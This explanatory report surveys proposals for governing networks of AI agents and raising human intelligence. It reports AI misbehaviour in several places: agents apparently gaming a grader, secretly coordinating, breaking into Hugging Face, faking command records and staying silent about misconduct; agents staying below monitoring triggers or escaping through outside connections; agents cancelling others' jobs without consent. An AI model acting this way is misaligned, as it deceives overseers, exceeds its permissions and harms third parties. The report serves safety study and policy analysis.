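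One proposal would confine agents to a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and law. If each layer missed 20 per cent of dangerous behaviour and their failures were independent, only 0.16 per cent would get past all four. If the layers all missed the same behaviour, as much as 20 per cent could get through.

The market rules are the most original part:

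- **Identity.** Every agent has a digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, which also covers any agents it creates.
- **Records.** A tamper-proof ledger stores agents' transactions and decisions, so investigators can trace harm to its source.
- **Bonds.** An agent deposits money before it takes on a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
- **Circuit breakers.** If activity becomes erratic, the market automatically slows some agents or pauses all non-essential work, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.
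- **Gateways.** Agents can reach the outside world, or other parts of the market, only through monitored connections.

The bond needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of getting caught, as with penalties for breaking a ban. If that chance is 90 per cent, a bond worth just over a ninth of the gain from cheating is enough. No bond would deter an agent that expected to take over the market. Agents might also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some triggers secret and changing them.

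Safety also costs money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. A harder problem is that agents need connections to the outside world to be useful, and any of those connections could let them escape. People could approve important actions, but a large market might produce far more requests than they could read.

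### What exists today

None of the five designs is close to complete:

| Design | What it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Published models and methods, and enough chips for many groups to use them | Open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones |
| Defensive acceleration | Better vaccines, secure software and other defences; liability rules; chips that need regular approval | Early products and start-ups, but no system for approving chips |
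| AI services | Limits on each service; impartial security services that are ready before dangerous agents appear | Many commercial AI services, but no worldwide security service |
| Multipolar singleton | Ways for AIs to watch one another, settle disputes and police rogues | Courts and treaties for humans, but nothing comparable for superhuman AIs |
| Market of agents | A register of owners, tamper-proof records, circuit breakers, trained overseers and insurers | Shared communication standards, while many of the safety measures are still research proposals |

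Some of the start-ups come from a defensive technology programme at the incubator Entrepreneur First, which 80,000 Hours' *Vitalik Buterin techno optimism* describes. The communication standards include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI systems to data sources, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents work together. These standards make it easier for agents to combine their abilities, so the technology for forming a patchwork AGI is ahead of the technology for controlling one.

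### Verification and exclusion

Members of a network would need to know three things about any AI they dealt with.

Someone has to check who each AGI in the network acts for. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a certain key, but not who that holder is. Without such checks, one owner could pose as thousands of independent members and fake a good reputation by having them trade with each other.

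The network would need to check which model each owner is running, because an owner could register a safe model and secretly replace it with another. Regular recertification would catch some substitutions. Chips that record what they run would be more reliable, but current ones might not withstand tampering.

A ledger records only what members do, so it would not reveal AIs operating outside the network. To find them, investigators would need the same satellites, electricity records and informants as inspectors enforcing a ban, and they could miss the same hidden clusters. But a network could tolerate a few small outsiders if its defences were good, whereas a ban has to prevent every dangerous project.

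Enforcement would be easiest inside the network. A market's operators could cancel a rogue AI's identity and freeze its money, and the owners of data centres could switch off its chips. Neither measure would stop an AI that had its own chips and no need to trade. Private companies would have no legal authority to attack it, so governments would have to do so. If a government were protecting the AI, others would have to consider sanctions or force, as they would under a ban. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want international agreements that leave no safe havens.

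### The case for dispersed power

Supporters accept these difficulties because a network doesn't require trusting anyone with all the power. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Drexler gives three reasons against letting one aligned AGI run the world: people could not agree on the values it should follow, nobody would trust it, and other powers would probably attack before it took control. A network might avoid all three problems because each group could keep its own AI and values without having to submit to another group.

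A network's strongest advantage over a defensive AGI is that it doesn't depend on a single owner or design. If the owner of one AI becomes a tyrant, others still have the means to resist, and if one design fails, others may still work. This advantage lasts only if power stays dispersed, and some of the proposed safeguards tend to concentrate it. Someone has to run a register of agents, a set of circuit breakers and a switch for the world's chips. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could seize these controls and use them as a weapon. For example, whoever controlled the register could declare any rival a rogue and cut it off.

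## Whether a network of AGIs would stay stable

A network of AGIs protects people only if defences keep up with attacks and the AIs do not act together against people. The AIs' failures also have to be mostly independent, so that some still work when others go wrong, and competition among the AIs has to leave people in charge.

### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how many resources an attack takes compared with defending against it. If attacking takes far fewer, one rogue AI could do more damage than all the others could prevent.

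Bostrom makes a similar argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to make. If people could have made the bombs from glass, metal and a battery, any angry person could have destroyed a city, and nobody knew in advance that physics would rule this out.

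Bostrom thinks a black ball would probably be fatal as long as states can't reliably stop individuals, the world can't reliably stop states, and a few people would use any weapon they could get. He considers very intrusive policing and effective global governance as remedies. A network of AGIs could do some of the policing, but it would also add many new actors that might use the weapon. Bostrom's argument is a reason for caution, even though he doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball.

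The number of actors matters even if each is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If each of n actors has a yearly chance q of launching a catastrophic attack that nobody stops, the chance of at least one such attack in t years is 1 − (1 − q)^(nt). With q at one in a million, the results are:

| Actors | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
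| 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

To keep the 50-year risk below 1 per cent with 10,000 actors, q would have to be about one in 50 million. Each time the number of actors grows tenfold, defences must let through a tenth of the previous share of attacks to keep the risk the same. The calculation assumes that q stays constant and that the actors behave independently. Better defences would lower q over time, and more powerful AI could raise it.

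Software is probably easier to defend. Developers can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, and they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first because they need to find only one flaw, but that with enough investment, defenders find nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage.

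Biological attacks are harder to defend against because nobody can send a repair to every human body. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States didn't authorise one until December. A virus also spreads by itself after a single release. But attackers need materials and laboratory skills, so defenders have a chance to stop them early, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Buterin's air filters and quick tests would help only if people had them in place before an outbreak.

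Recent discoveries in cryptography show that even software defences can take a long time to repair. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reports that in early November 2026, AI agents guided by human experts found two weaknesses in an old encryption standard. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

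A defence already exists, but organisations have to adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch in the first half of 2027, and many others will probably take longer. Switching can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. Defenders were lucky that both companies that made the discovery warned the US government first and withheld their methods. If thousands of owners had equally capable AIs, a criminal might have found the weaknesses first.

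### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI showed how AIs can behave when one of them finds a way to break the rules. The company was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them, mostly ones whose tasks happened to be impossible, found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached private data there.

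The agents mainly wanted to pass the evaluation. They had worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 hoped to learn about the grader or gain access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 also wanted to help the other agents. An AI made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them in detail.

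The agents organised themselves quickly. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Other agents developed rules for sharing equipment and signed their messages to prevent impersonation. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person to the others' misconduct, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false records, because agents had developed a way to appear to run one command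 while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

Mutual restraint occasionally worked. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher from a hijacked account, and dropped the plan after a third agent objected. But over 90 per cent of the agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. The attack faded when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest.

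This is poor evidence about AIs with different owners and competing goals. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The agents also had similar tasks, and a researcher told the investigators that they had some training in how to collaborate. The evidence is much stronger for a network with many copies of one model, where other copies might help a rogue copy instead of stopping it. Developers could give agents a simple way to report misconduct and train them to use it, which would address one reason the agents stayed silent.

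The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents like OpenAI's across all the major AI companies.

### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

A group of agents can do harm without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. It tested five models on two programming tasks, each with a safety goal and a business goal that no program could fully meet together, to see how much safety each team would give up.

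In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the weakest two. The other task involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

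Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably make teams safer, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on one task. The best arrangement combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This made teams about as safe as single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly as safe on the news task for every model but one. A similar arrangement also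 worked best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

All those agents shared a goal, whereas the members of a network would serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied that case in 77 scenarios with five models from three developers. They compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. These are the average results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, of patients handled successfully:

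| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | Best result with changes to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the single agent in groups of four and eight, with a leader told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for approving code | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a leader and a stated order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3%, with stricter rules for booking urgent patients |

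In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often placed the order before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the software.

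Larger groups had more passive members. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

These experiments tested ordinary cooperation, not the containment of a rogue AI, but containment would also require someone to notice a problem and take responsibility for it. The most common remedy was a leader, which brings back some of the concentrated power a network is meant to avoid. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that form on their own may not have a leader. The clinic results are more encouraging for a network, because good common rules were enough for separate agents to outperform the single agent.

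### Flaws that many AIs share

Suppose ten AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of seriously mistaken goals, and 2 percentage points of that risk come from a flaw in a model that all ten use. The chance that most of them have mistaken goals is then about 2 per cent, more than 100 times what it would be if the risks were independent. Adding more AIs that use the same model would not reduce that 2 per cent risk.

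Today's models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using AIs from several developers would therefore give less protection than one would expect from the number of developers.

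Similar AIs can also react alike to the same news. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a tip about the route led the agents to crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

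A false alarm could have a similar effect on a network. If most members used similar models, one misleading message might persuade them all to attack a harmless AI or ignore a dangerous one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams of AI agents tend to compromise between expert and non-expert views. This tendency makes them more resistant to hostile members, but it also wastes expertise and grows stronger in larger teams. A network that averaged its members' opinions might overrule the one AI that had correctly spotted a threat.

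Investigators face the same difficulty. METR had so many long transcripts from the July attack that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. The model often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. AI police should therefore run on different models from the AIs they watch, preferably ones that other developers trained on different data.

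### Whether people would stay in charge

A network could contain every rogue AI and still leave people with little power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote, pay taxes and fight. If AIs take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and people will have fewer ways to influence them.

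The process would not require a hostile AI. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors have done so. Its government then depends more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from workers, and has less reason to care what workers want. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Each step may be reasonable for whoever takes it, even if almost everyone dislikes the result.

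The blogger Scott Alexander described an extreme version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Turchin and colleagues summarise it as an evolving system of market agents that destroys human values for the sake of growth. For example, an automated mine could sell metal to an automated robot factory that sold its robots back to the mine. Both companies could grow for decades without making anything a person wanted.

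One reply is that people would own the AIs. Pensioners and shareholders already live well without working, and an economy with advanced AI could be rich enough to support everyone. But pensioners and shareholders rely on courts and police to protect what they own, and the people who staff those institutions expect to need the same protection one day. Ownership would be less secure if AIs ran those institutions and the government no longer needed the owners' cooperation. People who owned little would depend on others' generosity from the start.

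A better reply is that aligned AIs could help people see the danger and prevent it. Voters could ask their AIs which laws would preserve human control, and the AIs could help negotiate and enforce them. This might work if people acted while they still had power. But aligning each AI with its owner is not enough, because an AI that faithfully helps one company beat its rivals may still contribute to a result the company's owners would regret.

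*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that organisations that tell their agents to respect a shared resource lose out to competitors that don't, so a common authority has to enforce the limits. The same applies to a country that reserves important decisions for people if its rivals let AI make them faster and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they can't show how far it would go or how quickly. This mechanism is a particular problem for a network because competition between AI owners is built into the design.

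### War, merger or a single winner

Turchin and colleagues leave open whether a network would stay stable, collapse into war or end as the dictatorship of one AI. The answer depends heavily on takeoff speed. If every AI follows the same growth curve, a developer's lead in time becomes a larger lead in power as growth speeds up. For a lead of three months, the advantage would be:

| Time for every AI's power to double | Leader's power compared with a rival's |
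|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

A leader with nine rivals, all three months behind, would be stronger than all of them combined if power doubled in less than about 29 days. Scher and colleagues think that AIs doing AI research could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. If this took only months, today's small gaps between developers could be enough to end a network of AGIs.

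AIs' self-improvement might also slow as they advance, and rivals would then catch up. Turchin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that self-improvement may follow a logarithmic curve, on which each gain takes longer than the last. Espionage could narrow the gaps too.

The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why war is most likely when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two AIs could fight a war that would destroy a fifth of all the available resources and leave the rest to the winner, and the stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth, on average, 48 per cent of the original resources to the stronger AI and 32 per cent to the weaker one, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave the stronger AI between 48 and 68 per cent.

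Now suppose the stronger AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. The weaker AI could then expect only 8 per cent from a war, so its rival could force it to accept little more than that. Unless the stronger AI can bind itself to today's deal, the weaker one does better by fighting now. A fast takeoff would often produce such shifts.

AIs may be better than governments at making binding promises. They might inspect one another's code, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals and give it their resources. This merger would prevent war, but it would also create a singleton. People would do well under it only if the AIs that negotiated the merger had represented them faithfully, and no independent AI would remain to correct a mistake.

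A network has the best chance of lasting if takeoff is slow, defence is easy and no AI can grow much faster than the others. A slow takeoff would also give people time to write and test rules for the network. But it would give companies and governments more time to replace people with AI, so the rules would have to protect human control as well as prevent war.

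## How human intelligence could be raised, and by how much

The main proposals for raising human intelligence so that people can stay in control of AI are choosing or changing people's genes, connecting brains to computers, running a copy of a brain as software, and having people work with AI tools.

Estimates of the genetic gains usually use IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. For comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that an extra year of school raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

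### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over a random embryo is:

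gain = i × s × a

Here i is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. The spread s is the standard deviation of the genetic differences among siblings, in IQ points, and the accuracy a is the correlation between the score and those differences.

For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set s at 7.5 points in their 2014 paper on embryo selection, as the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains. This is the spread expected if genes account for half the variation in IQ. With an ideal predictor, a is 1 and the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

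Real predictors are much less accurate. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. Under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption about genes, its accuracy is √(0.043/0.5), or about 0.29, and the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points. Karavani and colleagues got about 3 points when they simulated the embryos' genomes, and about 2.5 with five embryos, a more typical number for one round of IVF. The two papers agree on the arithmetic, but their results differ because Shulman and Bostrom assumed a perfect score and Karavani and colleagues used the best one available.

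Scores have improved since. *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic magazine article by Kirkegaard, reports that a score from the company Herasight explains 16 per cent of the variation in a British sample. Part of that could reflect differences between families, which don't help in choosing among siblings. Herasight therefore also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings, and its results imply an accuracy of about 0.50, or a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos. The test had only 13 questions, and a standard correction for its unreliability raises the accuracy to about 0.64 and the gain to 7.4 points. Outsiders can't reproduce the score, because Herasight has kept the method secret. The score also worked less well for people without European ancestry, keeping about 66 per cent of its strength among African Americans.

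| Predictor | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used in 2019 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Herasight, corrected | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| Ideal | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

(Gains in IQ points, from the formula with s = 7.5.)

People disagree about how much further the scores can improve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, argues that the usual methods could explain at most about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected result is just below that ceiling. Correcting for unreliable tests would probably raise the ceiling as well as the result, but a score near the ceiling has little room to improve without new methods,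 such as reading rare genetic variants.

These gains are also averages, and individual children would vary widely. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, selection raises a child's expected IQ to 106, but the child still has about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. They also tested a genetic score for height on 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families and was shorter than the family average in five.

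IVF reduces the gain from embryo selection because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated that these losses would cut the realistic gain to less than one IQ point with the polygenic scores available in 2016.

Parents can already buy polygenic embryo selection from companies such as Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, 2026). *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned it isn't ready for clinics. The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the evidence still comes from models instead of births. Progress Educational Trust's *genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported after Karavani's study that British law allows embryo screening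 only to prevent serious disease.

A child conceived this year would not start a research career until about 2050. The effect on society would be small at first. A gain of 7.4 IQ points would make a child about four and a half times as likely to score above 145. But if parents used embryo selection for 1 per cent of births, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by only about 3.5 per cent. In an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman and Bostrom similarly judged that selection by itself might have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years. They expected much larger changes if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

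### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Stem cells can multiply almost without limit, so eggs made from them would remove the shortage of embryos. A couple could choose from a hundred instead of five, although the table shows that this would only about double the gain. Breeding several generations in the laboratory would do far more. Shulman and Bostrom describe the cycle, called iterated embryo selection, in four steps:

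1. Test a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 58 points with an ideal predictor, or 37 with Herasight's corrected accuracy. Both figures are upper limits, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the score becomes less accurate as breeding separates the variants it measures from nearby ones that affect the brain. Nobody has tested whether effects measured in ordinary people still add up so far outside the normal range. The children would also be less closely related to the couples who raised them, and the programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated the cost at $1 million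 to $100 million, which a programme could spread over many children.

The complete cycle has so far worked only in mice, if at all. In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups. Doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had made early human egg cells from blood, inside miniature lab-grown ovaries. This is the company's own claim, and the eggs are immature. Langtree's *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (2026) explains that the company still has to grow the follicles containing the eggs to the stage at which a doctor would normally collect eggs, and then show that the eggs are safe.

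Research on making sperm is at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania turned human skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into early-stage sperm cells, the most advanced result so far according to Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). They mixed the human cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and implanted the mixture in mice. After six months, the human cells had become spermatogonia, which normally produce sperm, but most stopped there and none matured, according to the Chinese news report *实验室培养精子* (文, 2026). EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* adds that a few had begun the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes.

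Hayashi predicted in July 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making viable human sex cells, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. Repeated selection would take more years to develop, because each round could add new errors to the cells. Even if it began five years after that birth, the resulting children would not be adults until the late 2050s.

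### Editing genes

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain would not depend on which variants the parents passed on. The essay *How to Make Superbabies* claims that about 300 edits could give someone a stronger genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived, if scientists had a million genomes matched to IQ scores to show which edits to make.

That estimate is a calculation, and nobody has made anything like 300 edits in an embryo that became a child. Editing embryos also requires better information than selecting them. A polygenic score can work by using variants that don't affect intelligence but tend to be inherited along with ones that do, and editing those variants would achieve nothing. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that raised intelligence might increase the risk of a disease.

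Editing an embryo safely gets harder as the number of edits grows. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of causing no serious damage, an embryo would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 edits unharmed. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would be 74 per cent, which is still far too low. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues tried to repair one gene in human embryos with CRISPR, the standard editing tool, and found that cutting the DNA often destroyed part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools that change single DNA letters without cutting both strands avoid much of this damage, but they can still change the wrong letter.

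The only known children born from edited embryos are three whom the Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to make resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to do so. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

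Editing adults' genes would avoid waiting for children to grow up. Doctors in Philadelphia showed in 2025 that they could design an edit for one sick baby within months, but they corrected a single gene in the liver. Changing hundreds of genes in billions of brain cells is much harder. Many of the relevant variants also probably act while the brain is developing, so editing them later might do little.

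### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records the activity of brain cells, and software translates it into commands or words. Most implanted interfaces are for people with paralysis, and few people have one. In *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain-computer interfaces*, Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal counted 67 people in trials up to the end of 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its first device in January 2024 and said two years later that 21 people had joined its trials.

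The best results restore an ability that someone has lost:

| Task | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant (company figure, 2024) | – | 8 |
| Neuralink's engineers using a mouse (company figure, 2024) | – | 10 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford (2023), about a quarter of words wrong | 62 words a minute | 6 |
| Attempted speech, UC Davis (2024), about 97 per cent of words right | 32 words a minute | 3 |
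| Ordinary conversation | 150 words a minute | 15 |

(The rates for speech assume about six bits per word and ignore errors.)

These are remarkable results for a person who can't move or speak, but none of the implants gives its user a faster connection than a healthy person has. Better implants will probably close the gap, but going far beyond a healthy person's speed may be impossible, because the slow part seems to be the brain. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second in tasks ranging from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, though their senses take in about a billion bits a second. An implant that sent data into the brain faster would not make its owner think faster.

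Bostrom was similarly doubtful in 2014. According to *SRG 4*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, he thought interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of substantial health risks.

Stimulating the brain comes closer to improving how it works. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used electrodes already implanted in 25 epilepsy patients to stimulate the brain whenever it seemed unlikely to store a word. The patients remembered about 15 per cent more words. But many people with epilepsy have memory problems, and recalling words from a list is a small part of intelligence. No trial has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's general intelligence.

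Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to communicate with far more brain cells by using molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding, but no results in people. Safer devices would make trials in healthy volunteers easier to justify. Such devices might then help with attention or memory, but the gain can't be estimated because no effect has been measured.

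### Copying a brain

To make an upload, also called a whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every cell and connection to produce a map called a connectome. A simulation would then have to reproduce how each cell behaves and how the connections change as the person learns. The upload would be no more intelligent than the original person at first, but it could run faster, and its owners could make thousands of copies.

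Scientists have mapped only very small brains completely:

| Animal | Brain cells (neurons) | Complete map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Yes, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Yes, 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | No, only pieces |
| Human | About 86 billion | No, only pieces |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. People also have to correct the software's tracing mistakes, which took about 33 person-years for the fly and would take 20 million for a human brain at the same rate per neuron. AI could do much of this checking, but microscopes would still have to photograph the tissue.

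A map of a brain's connections, or connectome, is not enough to simulate the brain, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the cell's chemistry changes it. Biologists have had the roundworm's connectome for 40 years and still can't simulate everything the worm does. Work on the fly has gone better. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model from the fly's connectome and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, though this is still far from reproducing an individual fly's memories.

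Computing power may not be the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating one in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, and 10^22 if the model must include the cells' detailed electrical behaviour. The simple model would need about a thousand H100 chips running at full speed, and the detailed one about ten million, which is about half the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, so any date for the first human emulation is a guess. A convincing emulation of a mouse would probably have to come first, and nobody is close to making one.

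### Working with AI tools

AI tools are the only method that already helps large numbers of adults, and randomised trials have measured how much they help. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks in 2023. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated 18 per cent better, and the weakest writers gained the most.

How much AI helps people depends on whether the task suits it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better answers. On a problem chosen to mislead the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. Users may not notice such losses. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers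 took 19 per cent longer with AI on projects they knew well, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

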